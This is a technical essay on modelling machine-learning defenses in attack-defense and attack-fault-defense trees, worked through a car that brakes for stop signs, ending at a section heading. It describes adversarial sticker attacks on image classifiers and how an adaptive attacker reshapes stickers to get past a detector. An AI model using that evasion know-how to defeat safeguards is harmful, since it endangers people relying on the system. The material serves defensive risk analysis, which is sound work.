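# Machine-learning defenses as countermeasure nodes in attack-defense trees, and the failures they add

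## Background: fault trees, attack trees and attacks on machine-learning models

An attack-defense tree is a diagram that shows how an attacker can reach a goal and which countermeasures could prevent it. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) lists voting systems, industrial control systems and communication between vehicles among the subjects that analysts have studied with this family of diagrams. When the target is a machine-learning model (a program that has learned its task from examples rather than from written rules), some countermeasures make the system worse even when nobody is attacking it, by lowering its accuracy or raising false alarms.

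A tree that shows only what a defense blocks leaves out the harm the defense can cause. To include that harm, an analyst needs the fault tree, which deals with accidents, as well as the attack tree and a few terms from research on how to fool machine-learning models.

### Gates, top events and cut sets

Engineers at Bell Labs devised the fault tree in the early 1960s to analyse a ballistic missile. The analyst starts with one unwanted outcome, called the top event, and traces its causes down to basic events, which are failures simple enough that they need not be divided further. Gates between the levels specify how failures combine to cause the event above them.

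Ruijters and Stoelinga, in *Fault Tree Analysis*, explain the gates using the example of a small computer. It has one bus (the shared line that carries data between the parts), one power supply, two processors and three memory units. The top event is that the computer fails while somebody is using it.

- An OR gate passes a failure upwards if any of its inputs fails. The computer goes down if the bus fails or if the computing part fails.
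- An AND gate passes a failure upwards only if all of its inputs fail. The computing part contains two units, and both have to fail. Each unit fails if its own processor, the power supply or the memory fails.
- A k-out-of-n gate passes a failure upwards if at least k of its n inputs fail. The memory survives the loss of one unit but not of two, so it sits under a 2-out-of-3 gate.

A cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event, and it is minimal if no smaller part of it would be enough. Given that the computer is in use, this tree has six minimal cut sets: the bus alone, the power supply alone, the two processors together, and each of the three possible pairs of memory units. The power supply is a cut set by itself even though it sits below an AND gate, because the drawing shows the same power supply twice, once under each computing unit, and its failure disables both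 units.

The same mistake can occur in calculations. Suppose that every component fails with probability 0.1, independently of the others. For an AND gate, the analyst multiplies the failure probabilities of the inputs; for an OR gate, the analyst multiplies the probabilities that each input survives and subtracts the result from one. The memory then fails with probability 0.028 and the whole computer with probability of about 0.22, mostly because of the bus and the power supply. An analyst who worked up the tree gate by gate and treated the two computing units as independent would get about 0.14, which would be correct only if each unit had its own power supply and set of memory.

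The power supply is in the tree, but Ruijters and Stoelinga also describe common-cause failures, where a cause missing from the tree disables several components. An example is a manufacturing defect that a part shares with its spare. No algorithm can find these causes from the tree alone, so an expert has to suspect them and add them.

### Chance and choice

In 1991 Weiss adapted fault trees to security, calling them threat logic trees. The name "attack tree" came later in the decade, and *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) introduced it to readers of a programmers' magazine. The root of an attack tree is the attacker's goal and the leaves are attack steps.

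Fault trees and attack trees are the same mathematical object if they have no gates that depend on the order of events. *Attack Trees vs. Fault Trees*, by Budde, Kolb and Stoelinga, illustrates this with a wooden fence gate. The gate breaks if the planks rot or the hinges rust, and rusting takes iron, damp and time. An intruder gets through by cracking the planks or forcing the hinges, and forcing them takes a weak alloy, a crowbar and enough strength. Both trees have the form "a or (b and c and d)", so they have the same minimal cut sets.

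What differs is the meaning of a leaf. Planks rot with some probability whether or not anyone wants them to. Nobody swings a crowbar by accident. So a leaf of a fault tree stands for chance and a leaf of an attack tree stands for choice, and this changes the arithmetic even where the drawing stays the same. At an OR gate in a fault tree the analyst wants the total probability that something below it goes wrong. In an attack tree the usual figure is the highest probability among the branches, on the assumption that the attacker picks the most promising one. Budde and colleagues work through a tree that yields 0.455 if its leaves are faults and 0.35 if they are attack steps, from identical starting values. (The lower figure is only right for an attacker who gets one try. Someone who can move on to the next branch after a failure does better than the maximum.)

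Another, more practical reason to treat the leaves differently is that nobody has good statistics on attacks. A manufacturer can measure how long a pump lasts, but not how likely someone is to attack a particular pump next year. Steiner and Liggesmeyer give accidental events a probability but prefer to rate security events on a scale such as low, medium and high.

An attack-fault tree combines a fault tree with an attack tree, so that a single top event can have both accidental failures and attack steps among its leaves. Kumar and Stoelinga introduced it in *Quantitative Security and Safety Analysis with Attack-Fault Trees* (2017). *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) gives the example of a drone that can hit a person because a rotor is damaged or because its trajectory is out of control, which a miscalculation can cause. An attacker can also cause a crash by flooding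 the drone with messages, but the original fault tree had no event to which this attack could be attached. The combined tree has a new event in the middle, "messages get lost", with the attack underneath it.

When a tree has leaves for both accidental failures and attack steps, the attacker's best choice can depend on which failures have already happened. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2024) gives each accidental failure a probability and each attack step a cost. In its smallest example, a system stops if either of its two components fails. A component fails only if it suffers a fault, which has probability 0.5, and the attacker also spends 10 on attacking it. An attacker who must commit in advance can spend 10 to succeed with probability 0.5, or 20 to succeed with probability 0.75. An attacker who can see the faults first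 also succeeds with probability 0.75 but spends at most 10, because they attack only a component that already has a fault.

*Querying Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (Soltani, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2025) adds a third type of leaf for defenses, the countermeasure node, which an analyst can switch on and off.

### How attackers fool a model, and five defenses

An image classifier takes the colour values of an image's pixels and returns a label, such as "stop sign". An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make the model return the wrong label, often through changes a person would hardly notice. Brink, van Stijn and colleagues, in *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*, a whitepaper from the Dutch research organisation TNO, mention a hamster that a model labelled as a burrito.

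Attacks on models can be sorted into five kinds. An attacker can tamper with the training data (poisoning), plant a hidden trigger in the model (a backdoor), alter the inputs to a trained model (evasion), use access to the model to learn about its training data (membership inference), or use that access to copy the model (model stealing). Putting stickers on a road sign so that a model misreads it is an evasion attack. An attacker can also use a stolen copy of a model to prepare an evasion attack.

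How hard evasion is depends on what the attacker can see. With white-box access, the attacker can see the model's inner workings and compute its gradient, which shows which way to change each pixel to push the model towards a mistake. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, but can still train a substitute model that imitates the target, craft adversarial examples on the substitute, and use them on the target.

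Some defenses try to make the gradient useless to an attacker. Brink and colleagues report that researchers then found white-box attacks that get past these defenses, and that an attacker can also get past them by using a substitute model. An adaptive attacker knows the defense and designs the attack around it. This matters when reading test results, because a defense that stops earlier attacks may do nothing against an adaptive attacker.

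Nominal accuracy is the share of ordinary, unattacked inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a stated kind of attack. Accuracy under faint pixel changes is a poor guide to accuracy under stickers, and testing with a weak attack overstates the model's robustness. Some defenses add a detector, a separate check for suspicious inputs. Its false alarm rate is the share of ordinary inputs that it wrongly flags.

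Five defenses come up again and again in what follows.

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to the training data so that the model learns to get them right. According to Brink and colleagues, the hard part is choosing examples that represent the attacks the model will face.

Input preprocessing transforms each picture before it reaches the model, to try to remove the attacker's changes. One version, feature squeezing, reduces the number of colours and smooths differences between pixels, which forces the attacker to make stronger and more visible changes.

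Anomaly detection looks for abnormal inputs or model behaviour and triggers a response when it finds them. For example, a detector can compare the model's output on the original picture with its output on a squeezed copy and treat a large difference as a warning.

Sensor fusion combines the camera with other sources, such as a laser scanner or a map of sign locations. A sticker that changes the camera image does not change the map, so the attacker may have to defeat more than one source.

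An ensemble is a group of models that classify the same picture and combine their answers by vote. An attacker has to alter the picture so that enough of the models get it wrong to change the result.

### The example: a car that brakes for stop signs

A car might brake automatically whenever a model detects a stop sign in a picture from its camera. An attacker along the road may try to fool the model with stickers.

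This car can fail to brake at a sign, or it can brake where there is no sign and get hit from behind. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes a similar pair of opposite failures in a doorbell, which can stay silent when someone pushes the button or ring when nobody has. The handbook recommends defining separate top events when an analysis covers more than one failure, so the car gets two trees.

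The top event of the first tree is a missed sign: the car passes a stop sign without braking. NASA recommends small steps, from each event to its immediate causes and no further. Done that way, with no defense in place, the tree has an OR gate at the top and looks like this:

- The camera delivers no usable picture, because of dirt, glare or a broken part (chance).
- The brakes do not respond to the command (chance).
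- The model misreads the sign. This is an OR gate with two branches:
  - The model misreads an ordinary sign that nobody has touched (chance).
  - A sticker attack succeeds. This is an AND gate, and all of the following have to happen:
    - The attacker works out a pattern of stickers, either on a copy of the model or on a substitute (choice, under an OR gate).
    - The attacker puts the stickers on the sign (choice).
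    - The model misreads the sign with those stickers on it (chance).

"The model misreads the sign" does the same job here as the lost messages did for the drone. Accident and attack meet there.

The last leaf belongs in the attack branch because the attacker can choose the pattern but not the light, angle or distance at which the camera will capture it, so even a good pattern sometimes fails. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg handles uncertain attacks in this way, splitting an attack step that may fail into a step the attacker pays for and a chance event the attacker cannot observe beforehand, joined by an AND gate.

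The tree has five minimal cut sets. Three contain a single accident each: no usable picture, no response from the brakes, and an ordinary misreading. The other two are sticker attacks, one for each way of finding the pattern, and each needs three events.

The top event of the second tree is needless braking, where the car brakes hard although there is no stop sign. This tree is much smaller, with one OR gate and two leaves.

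- The model reports a stop sign where none stands, perhaps because of a red advertisement (chance).
- The brakes engage without a command (chance).

If the model reports a sign that is not there, the car may brake when it should not, even though the brakes work correctly. In NASA's terminology, this is a fault of the brakes but not a failure, because they responded correctly to a mistaken command.

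The second tree leaves out the attacker for simplicity. A real attacker could put stickers on another kind of sign so that the model mistakes it for a stop sign. The attacker in this example only wants the model to miss stop signs and only tampers with stop signs, so all needless braking is accidental before any defense is added.

Robust accuracy against stickers relates to the last leaf of the attack branch. Nominal accuracy relates to two leaves in different trees, because missing an ordinary stop sign and seeing one in an advertisement both lower it. If a defense lowers nominal accuracy, we cannot tell from that figure alone whether the car will miss more signs or brake unnecessarily more often.

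## What a countermeasure node is

The car's two trees contain accidents and attack steps, but none of the carmaker's defenses against them. Suppose the carmaker installs a detector that checks each picture against a squeezed copy. The detector should stop the sticker attack, so it belongs next to that attack in the tree, and attack-defense trees have a notation for this.

### Defenses that attackers can attack

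*Attack-defense trees* (Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, 2014) defines a tree with two kinds of node, one for the attacker's goals and one for the defender's. A node can be refined, which means giving it children of its own kind that break its goal into smaller goals under an AND or an OR. A node can also have one child of the opposite kind, called its countermeasure. A countermeasure can have its own countermeasure, so attacks and defenses can alternate down the tree.

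Their example is a data centre. Burglars can force the locks or get a key, so the company hires a security guard. The burglars can then bribe the guard, steal the guard's keys or overpower the guard, which takes both superior numbers and weapons. The company can counter all of this by installing cameras that somebody watches from another building.

The player whose goal is at the root is the proponent, and the other player is the opponent. In the data centre, the company is the proponent because the root goal is to protect its customers' data. If the sticker attack on the car is drawn as its own tree, the attacker is the proponent. The detector goes under the attack, and the adaptive attacker's next step goes under the detector. In that step, the attacker redesigns the stickers so that the model makes the same mistake on the squeezed copy and the detector finds no difference.

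Each node can have only one countermeasure, but an analyst who wants three defenses against one attack can give the attack a single defense node and refine that node into three with an OR.

### Attack and not defense

In the simplest reading of the tree, a leaf is true if the player carries out its action and false otherwise. AND and OR work as before. A node with a countermeasure evaluates to "attack AND NOT defense".

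With a counter-attack under the defense, the formula becomes "attack AND NOT (defense AND NOT counter-attack)". So the sticker attack succeeds if the detector is off, or if it is on but the attacker has redesigned the stickers. *Beyond 2014* (Wideł, Audinot and colleagues, 2019) explains that a set of steps that was enough in the plain attack tree may fail once the defender can respond, and the attacker then has to add a step that defeats the countermeasure.

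Some defenses only work if several parts work together. A detector can stop an attack only if its warning triggers a response. The car might fall back on its map of sign locations, for example. Roy, Kim and Trivedi's attack countermeasure trees (2012) can represent such defenses. As Kordy and colleagues describe them, the countermeasures include both detection and mitigation and can sit at any level of the tree. Roy, Kim and Trivedi tried the method on attacks on internet routing, attacks on an industrial control system and attacks by a malicious insider.

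An attack-defense tree can express the same idea with an AND under the defense node, giving "attack AND NOT (detection AND response)". The attack succeeds if either detection or response is missing. The separate labels add a reminder to ask about both. A detector's detection rate measures only the first, and a car that ignores a correct warning is as exposed as a car without a detector.

True and false are too coarse to describe a defense that works only some of the time, so Kordy and colleagues also allow a three-step scale: ineffective, partly effective and fully effective. AND takes the lowest of its inputs and OR takes the highest. NOT swaps the two ends of the scale and leaves the middle unchanged. If detection is partly effective and the response is fully effective, together they are partly effective, and so is an attack against them. If the defender leaves out either one, the attack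 is fully effective. The attack is therefore at least partly effective whatever the defender does.

This is closer to how machine-learning defenses behave, but "partly effective" could describe either a detector that catches nine attacks in ten or one that catches one in ten.

### Adding up the attacker's costs

To get a number for the whole tree, the analyst writes a value on each leaf and works upwards, using a rule for each kind of gate. Kordy and colleagues call such a value an attribute, and give the example of the lowest cost at which the attacker can succeed. They label their leaves with letters, but the calculation below uses labels from the car.

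- Working out the pattern costs 5 and putting up the stickers costs 7. The attacker needs both, so the analyst adds them: 12.
- The carmaker runs the detector. The attacker has no control over that, so this leaf gets an infinite cost.
- Redesigning the stickers to get past the detector costs 6. The attacker takes the cheaper of 6 and infinity: 6.
- The attacker has to carry out the attack and also beat the defense, so the total is 12 + 6 = 18.

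Without the redesign step, the total would be infinite and the attack would be impossible.

The rules for AND and OR gates swap when the gate belongs to the defender. If a defense needs both detection and a response, the attacker only has to defeat whichever costs less to defeat. If the defender has two defenses that each work alone, the attacker has to pay to defeat both.

If the analyst lists the step that costs 5 twice, the conditions under which the tree is true or false stay the same, but the total rises from 18 to 23. The higher total can be right, since locks for two doors cost twice as much as a lock for one. It can also be wrong, since one key may open three doors. The analyst has to decide whether a repeated leaf is a second copy or the same thing drawn twice, as with the shared power supply in the computer's fault tree. Kordy and colleagues turn this into a formal condition that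 an attribute must give the same value for any two trees the analyst counts as equivalent.

### Why a defense can never hurt in such a tree

Kordy and colleagues point out that the guard in the data centre carries keys to every room, so an attacker could use the guard to get in. They also point out that when a company requires strong passwords, people write them on sticky notes or use the same one for several accounts, and an attacker can then get the password from a less secure system.

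Both problems appear in their tree as attacks on the defense. But in the tree, a defeated defense has the same value as no defense. If a burglar steals the keys, "guard AND NOT stolen keys" is false, just as it would be without a guard. In reality, the company could be worse off than it was without a guard, because the burglar now has keys to rooms that were previously hard to enter.

This holds for every tree of this type. Making one input of an AND or an OR true can never make the output false, so these gates never reverse the effect of a leaf. A countermeasure does reverse it, because it contains a NOT. Each countermeasure also leads from one player to the other, and no leaf belongs to both players. So between a leaf and an attacker's goal, the effect of a defender's leaf is reversed an odd number of times and that of an attacker's leaf an even number. Switching on a defense can therefore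 stop an attack that would have succeeded, but it can never make a failed attack succeed.

A second obstacle for the car is that the harm may be unrelated to the attacker's goal. If a false alarm from the detector makes the car brake on an empty road, there has been no attack and no missed stop sign. An attack-defense tree whose root is "the attacker makes the car miss a stop sign" cannot represent this event.

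*Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021) has a small fault tree in which a fire and a locked door together form a cut set. In a tree about burglary, the same lock would be a defense. To see both effects, an analyst needs a tree that includes accidents and lets the lock help in one branch and do harm in another.

### Adding accidents: the attack-fault-defense tree

*Safety-Security Analysis via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (Soltani, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2024) introduced the attack-fault-defense tree, which extends the attack-fault tree with defense leaves and an inhibition gate.

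*Safety and Security Dependencies for Gridshield* (Soltani, Ozceylan and colleagues, 2026) describes the gate as having an input A and a trigger B, and evaluating to "A AND NOT B". The gate passes A on while B is inactive and blocks it while B is active. This is the same as the countermeasure formula, except that accidents can now appear on either side of it. A defense can block an accident as well as an attack, and it can also break down by chance.

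The inhibition gate can be confused with the "inhibit gate", which has long been used in ordinary fault trees. According to *A Survey of Automatic Generation of Attack Trees and Attack Graphs* (2023), the inhibit gate passes its input on only if a stated condition also holds, so it works like an AND gate with two inputs. Brooke and Paige brought it into security trees in 2003, according to a 2013 survey by Kordy and colleagues. An inhibition gate with a defense as its trigger lets an event through only while the defense is off, whereas an inhibit gate with the same defense as its condition lets the event through only while the defense is on.

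An analysis of harmful defenses needs to model both the attacks a defense blocks and the failures it causes. The detector blocks sticker attacks while it is on, and it raises false alarms only while it is on. In an attack-fault-defense tree, an analyst can model the false alarms with an ordinary AND gate that has the defense leaf as one of its inputs. The rules of attack-defense trees don't allow a defense leaf to be used this way.

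In their trees, Soltani and colleagues colour links that help the attacker purple and links that help the defender green, but they say that no consistent colouring is possible in general. They explain this with the example of a locked door, which keeps burglars out but makes it harder to escape from a fire.

### A small example with two defenses

Soltani and colleagues explain the method with a tree that has three accidents (C1, C2 and C3), two attack steps (A1 and A2) and two defenses (D1 and D2). Without the defenses, the top event occurs if C1 and A1 both happen, or if at least two of A1, A2 and C2 happen. This gives four minimal cut sets, each with two members.

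D1 guards against the combination of C1 and A1, and D2 guards the 2-out-of-3 gate. The remaining accident, C3, disables one of these defenses, but the 2026 article is inconsistent about which one. According to one sentence, C3 disables D2, yet the table of cut sets only makes sense if C3 disables D1.

| Defenses that are on | Minimal cut sets if C3 disables D1 | Minimal cut sets if C3 disables D2 |
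|---|---|---|
| None | {C1, A1}, {A1, A2}, {A1, C2}, {A2, C2} | {C1, A1}, {A1, A2}, {A1, C2}, {A2, C2} |
| D1 | {C1, A1, C3}, {A1, A2}, {A1, C2}, {A2, C2} | {A1, A2}, {A1, C2}, {A2, C2} |
| D2 | {C1, A1} | {C1, A1}, {A1, A2, C3}, {A1, C2, C3}, {A2, C2, C3} |
| D1 and D2 | {C1, A1, C3} | {A1, A2, C3}, {A1, C2, C3}, {A2, C2, C3} |

The middle column matches every row of the published table. It also matches the table's commentary, in which D2 eliminates three cut sets and D1 adds a member to one. The same table appears in *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (Soltani, Diale and colleagues, 2025), where the text does not specify which defense C3 disables. The sentence is probably a mistake, so C3 is treated as disabling D1 from here on.

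So a defense can remove a cut set or enlarge it. D2 removes three cut sets. D1 enlarges its cut set, because the top event now also requires the accident that disables D1. Enlarging a cut set is also an improvement, since more has to go wrong before the top event occurs.

The tree has a separate list of minimal cut sets for each choice of defenses, so two defenses give four lists and n defenses give 2ⁿ. The satellite paper covers a cloud service for ground stations with eight defenses, which would mean 256 lists. Soltani and colleagues instead print one list of 22 minimal cut sets and note which defenses eliminate each one. Six have no defense, including human error and an insider attack, and eliminating a software supply-chain attack takes two defenses at once.

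That format is much easier to read, but it assumes that defenses only remove or weaken existing cut sets. If switching on a defense creates a new cut set, the list has no row for it, while the full set of 2ⁿ lists would show it. One defense does create new cut sets in the Gridshield article, which is about a system that protects the power grid from too many charging cars.

The lists do not give likelihoods, so Soltani and colleagues have experts rate each accident's probability and each attack step's effort as low, medium or high. A cut set gets the probability of its least likely accident and the effort of its hardest attack step. If C1 has medium probability and C3 has low probability, switching on D1 lowers the probability of {C1, A1} from medium to low. They avoid adding ratings together because a rule such as "low effort plus low effort makes medium effort" would be arbitrary. But this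 means a cut set with one unlikely accident gets the same rating as a cut set with five, so they recommend looking at the size of the cut sets as well.

### Asking the tree about a defense

Instead of reading all 256 lists, an analyst can query the tree using AFDL, the query language in *Querying Attack-Fault-Defense Trees*. AFDL has three types of query. A Boolean query checks whether something holds in one particular combination of accidents, attack steps and defenses. A quantified query checks whether it holds in all combinations or in at least one. The third type returns the smallest combinations that lead to a given event, which Soltani and colleagues call minimal risk scenarios.

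The analyst can fix any leaf, including a defense, as true or false within a query. For the car, the question "is the detector always enough to prevent a missed sign?" becomes a query over all combinations with the detector set to 1. In LangAFDL, a simplified version of the language, the analyst lists such settings under "assume" and puts the question under "check". The paper demonstrates the notation on the satellite service and on Gridshield, and leaves software to future work.

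Unlike a cut set, a minimal risk scenario can have a defense among its members. This matters for harmful defenses, because "the detector is on and it raises a false alarm" can then count as a way for things to go wrong. AFDL also has everything required for a more direct test, although it is not among the paper's sample queries:

∃R (Top[D ↦ 1] ∧ ¬Top[D ↦ 0])

A defense D can do harm if at least one combination of accidents and attack steps causes the top event with D on but not with D off. In an attack-defense tree with the attacker's goal at the root, no such combination ever exists, by the argument about reversals. In an attack-fault-defense tree, the result depends on what the analyst has drawn, so finding no such combination might only mean that nobody thought of the false alarms.

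### Repairs, lower numbers, prices and second trees

A countermeasure node is only one way of accounting for a defense, and other ways can look much like it.

A repair, unlike a countermeasure, makes a failed component work again. If somebody wipes the dirt off the camera, the accident "no usable picture" is over. The map is a countermeasure because the car can brake by it while the camera is still dirty, so the accident continues but does not reach the top event. *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* lists repairs as an extension of fault trees and defenses as an extension of attack trees, and a system can have both.

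An analyst can also lower the success rate on a leaf instead of adding a countermeasure node. Suppose the detector reduces the success rate of sticker attacks from 0.8 to 0.2. Writing 0.2 on the leaf gives the right risk of attack, but the tree no longer shows the detector, so the analyst can't switch it off for comparison or attach false alarms to it. To keep the node, the analyst can draw the detector as a complete block that fails in a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, just as C3 disables D1. This gives the same success rate, since 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2.

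Then there is the price. Copae, Soltani and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2025), in *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes*, object that earlier work measured cost, damage and time only from the attacker's side, although defenders have limited resources too. A price is a number attached to a countermeasure node. It affects which defenses the carmaker can afford to switch on, but it does not block anything. (A detector that the carmaker has paid for and not installed stops no stickers.)

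Finally, an analyst can draw one tree of the system without the defense and another with it. SAFT-GT, the toolchain behind the drone example, works roughly like this. It generates attack-fault trees from the components in use and the flow of data between them. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* defines these trees as consisting of accidents, attack steps and gates, with no leaf for a defense. Outside the tree, a control loop uses the calculated risk to decide whether to reconfigure the drone in defense, for instance by breaking off the mission and flying back to the start.

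The second tree can include new failures in the reconfigured system, so the two-tree method can represent a harmful defense. But no node connects those failures to the defense, so an analyst has to find them by comparing the trees. With n independent defenses, there would again be 2ⁿ trees to compare.

### Can adversarial training be a countermeasure node?

A detector fits the definition easily, because someone can turn it off while the car is driving and the model will keep running as before. Adversarial training is harder to fit because it changes the model itself, so there is nothing to turn off once the car is on the road.

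Neither kind of tree requires a defense to have a switch that works during use, though. In an attack-defense tree a defense is an action that the defender carries out or does not, and in an attack-fault-defense tree it is a step that the defender chooses to activate. The choice can come before the car leaves the factory. "Adversarial training on" then means that the carmaker installs the hardened model, and "off" means that it installs the ordinary one. Setting the defense to 0 in a query describes a different car, whereas for the detector it describes the same car with one part turned off. (If the car carried both models and could change between them, the switch would be real.)

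Deciding what the node should block is harder. An inhibition gate over the sticker attack would treat the attack as impossible while the defense is on, which overstates the protection because a hardened model still misreads some stickers. The gate would also have no effect on the other leaves, even though the hardened model will make its own mistakes on ordinary signs and red advertisements.

It is more accurate to have the defense replace leaves. "The model misreads an ordinary sign" becomes an OR gate with two branches:

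- The ordinary model misreads the sign, AND adversarial training is off.
- The hardened model misreads the sign, AND adversarial training is on.

The same split applies when the model misreads a sign with stickers on it and when it reports a sign where there is none. One decision by the carmaker therefore changes three leaves in two trees.

Drawn this way, the tree for a missed sign has five minimal cut sets whether adversarial training is on or off, and they are the same size. The attacker still needs a pattern, stickers and a misreading. All of the training's effects are in the probabilities of the new leaves, so cut sets alone would show neither benefit nor harm from it.

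## When a countermeasure also causes failures

A locked door stops burglars but can trap residents in a fire. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) uses this as its running example to compare fourteen methods for modelling accidents and attacks together. It sorts the ways safety and security can affect each other into four kinds, taken from an earlier survey by Kriaa and colleagues.

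- Conditional dependency means that one requirement depends on the other. An airbag isn't safe if an intruder can easily set it off, as Nigam, Pretschner and Ruess (2018), in *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering*, point out.
- Mutual reinforcement means that a measure taken for one also helps the other. If a sender signs its messages to keep out forgeries, the receiver can also detect accidental corruption, so a separate checksum becomes superfluous.
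- Antagonism means that the two conflict, as with the lock. An emergency door has the opposite problem, because it lets people out of a burning building and may let intruders in.
- Independence means that neither affects the other.

A defense can belong under more than one of these headings. The car's detector might detect a picture spoiled by glare, which is reinforcement, and also raise an alarm at a good picture, which is antagonism.

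Kolb and colleagues define antagonism more exactly for trees. Two unwanted events share a child, and one of the two links runs through a NOT gate, so the child's presence contributes to one event and its absence to the other. (Their wording also implies that one of the two events always occurs, which is too strong even for the door, since a locked door harms nobody when there is no fire.) Standard fault trees and attack trees have no NOT gate, so they cannot represent this structure. None of the fourteen methods has a construct made for such interactions. They all reuse parts from older methods that dealt with only accidents or only attacks.

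### Help and harm in one formula

Suppose the top event T is that the car misses at least one stop sign during a trip. When the detector flags a picture, the car ignores the model and relies on its map of sign locations. Four events matter:

- D: the detector is on.
- A: somewhere on the route there is a sign with stickers that fool the model. The detector would flag it, and the map shows the sign.
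- N: the model misreads an ordinary sign and the detector would not notice.
- L: the detector would flag an ordinary sign that the model reads correctly, and the map doesn't show the sign because it is new.

The car misses a sign under this condition:

T = (A ∧ ¬D) ∨ N ∨ (D ∧ L)

With the detector off, the last part of the condition is always false, so the condition reduces to A ∨ N and the minimal cut sets are {A} and {N}. With the detector on, the first part is always false, so the condition reduces to N ∨ L and the minimal cut sets are {N} and {L}. Switching on the detector therefore removes {A} and adds {L}.

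D ∧ L is an added fault branch, meaning a part of the tree that can cause the top event only when a given defense is on. It meets the test for a harmful defense given at the end of the discussion of queries, because a trip with L but neither A nor N ends in a missed sign only if the detector is on. The detector still helps on trips with A but neither L nor N, which end in a missed sign only if it is off.

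| What happens on the trip | Detector off | Detector on |
|---|---|---|
| Only A | Misses the sign with stickers | Misses nothing |
| Only L | Misses nothing | Misses the new sign |
| A and L | Misses the sign with stickers | Misses the new sign |
| Only N | Misses the misread sign | Misses the misread sign |

If A and L both happen, the detector only determines which sign the car misses. Yet {A, L} is in neither list of minimal cut sets. To find such combinations, an analyst can take the condition for each setting of the detector and require both at once:

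(A ∨ N) ∧ (N ∨ L) = N ∨ (A ∧ L)

These are all the ways to miss a sign that the detector's switch cannot prevent.

### Non-coherent fault trees

Reliability engineers have argued about formulas of this kind for decades. They call a fault tree coherent if every leaf can affect whether the system fails and an additional failure can never make a failed system work again. In a non-coherent tree, a repair can cause the system to fail, and a further failure can restore it.

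A tree with a NOT gate can still be coherent. *An Efficient Real-time Method of Analysis for Non-coherent Fault Trees* (Remenyte-Prescott and Andrews, 2009) counts a tree as coherent if the NOT can be eliminated. In an attack-defense tree, renaming the leaf from "the detector is on" to "the detector is off" eliminates it, turning the formula A ∧ ¬D into a plain AND. If the tree also has a fault branch, renaming the leaf removes the NOT next to A but puts one next to L. Under either name, the defense appears in the formula both plain and negated. *Non-coherent Modelling in Compositional Fault Tree Analysis* (Sharvia and Papadopoulos, 2008) calls such an event biform.

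Minimal cut sets contain only things that go wrong, so a non-coherent tree needs a broader notion, the prime implicant, which is a smallest combination of events and absences of events that is enough to cause the top event. The formula for the car has four: {N}, {A, ¬D}, {D, L} and {A, L}. The usual simplification rules produce the first three but miss {A, L}, which is why the literature calls such a set "hidden". The consensus law produces it. If A causes the top event when D is false, and L causes it when D is true, then A and L together cause it regardless of D. Remenyte-Prescott and Andrews build this into their algorithm by giving each leaf three branches, for combinations in which the leaf has to be true, has to be false, or makes no difference.

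Their example is about a safety device that causes trouble by working. Gas flows through a pipe at high pressure. If the pipe leaks, a detector closes an isolation valve so that gas cannot build up near a possible source of ignition. But closing the valve raises the pressure behind it, where another source of ignition is always present. A relief valve has to vent the gas there or the pipe may rupture. An explosion therefore follows a leak in two ways:

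- The isolation valve fails to close and the first source ignites.
- The isolation valve closes and the relief valve fails.

The hidden third combination is a leak, a failed relief valve and ignition at the first source. It leads to an explosion whether or not the isolation valve closes.

*Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) calculates the probability of an explosion in this example. If the leak, the ignition and the failure of each valve all have probability 0.05, the probability of an explosion is 0.0025. Adding the probabilities of all three combinations gives 0.002625, which is 5% too high, because the hidden combination covers cases that the other two already include. The review calls the hidden combination a mathematical implication and not a practical scenario, since the isolation valve will already have closed or failed to close before the relief valve matters.

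The same holds for {A, L}. On any trip the detector is either on or off, so an analyst should not add the probability of {A, L} to the risk of a missed sign. The carmaker can still use the set to identify trips on which neither setting of the detector helps and something else, such as the age of the map, has to change.

The coherent approximation is a common shortcut that is much more dangerous for a defense than for a valve. It deletes every negated event, on the grounds that parts nearly always work and so "the valve works" is almost certain. In the gas example this changes the result from 0.0025 to about 0.0026. In the car's formula it deletes ¬D and leaves {A}, {N} and {D, L}. The sticker attack then succeeds whether the detector is on or off, while the false alarm still requires the detector to be on, so the defense appears to do only harm. The assumption fails here because the carmaker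 decides whether the detector is on, so "the detector is off" is not almost certain. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* reports that some software applies this approximation and that other programs let the user turn it off, so an analyst should check how their program handles it before entering a defense.

### The case against NOT gates

The Fault Tree Handbook of 1981 left out NOT gates. Sharvia and Papadopoulos report that it considered a component failure that prevents a system failure too unlikely to include. Others have argued that if a working part contributes to an accident, engineers should change the design instead of the diagram.

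Andrews replied in *To Not or Not to Not* (2000) that NOT gates matter especially for systems that perform several tasks, where leaving them out can produce false minimal cut sets. Sharvia and Papadopoulos also describe earlier work by Johnston and Matthews, who showed that including a NOT can help a designer find a remedy. If a damaged pipe leaks oil only while the pump is supplying it, shutting off the supply prevents the leak. A tree without the NOT lists "damaged pipe" as a sufficient cause, so the designer has no reason to consider the pump.

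The prime implicant {D, L} points to a similar remedy, in which the car could switch the detector off on roads newer than the map. Whether this is wise depends on how likely stickers are on those roads. A tree with {L} as a plain cut set would not show this option.

The handbook's objection is also weak for countermeasures in particular. Although it would be odd for a broken pump to save a factory, a detector that is off raises no false alarms, so it can't cause the failures that false alarms lead to.

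The complaint that non-coherent trees are harder to analyse is more justified. They usually have more prime implicants than a coherent version has minimal cut sets, and these tend to be longer. Engineers also rank components by importance, meaning how much each contributes to the system's failure. Andrews and Beeson (2003) warned in *Birnbaum's Measure of Component Importance for Noncoherent Systems* that the existing measures were designed strictly for coherent trees and were generally inaccurate for others. Such a measure would not reliably rank the car's defenses if one of them has an added fault branch.

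### Gridshield: fewer single points of failure, most of them new

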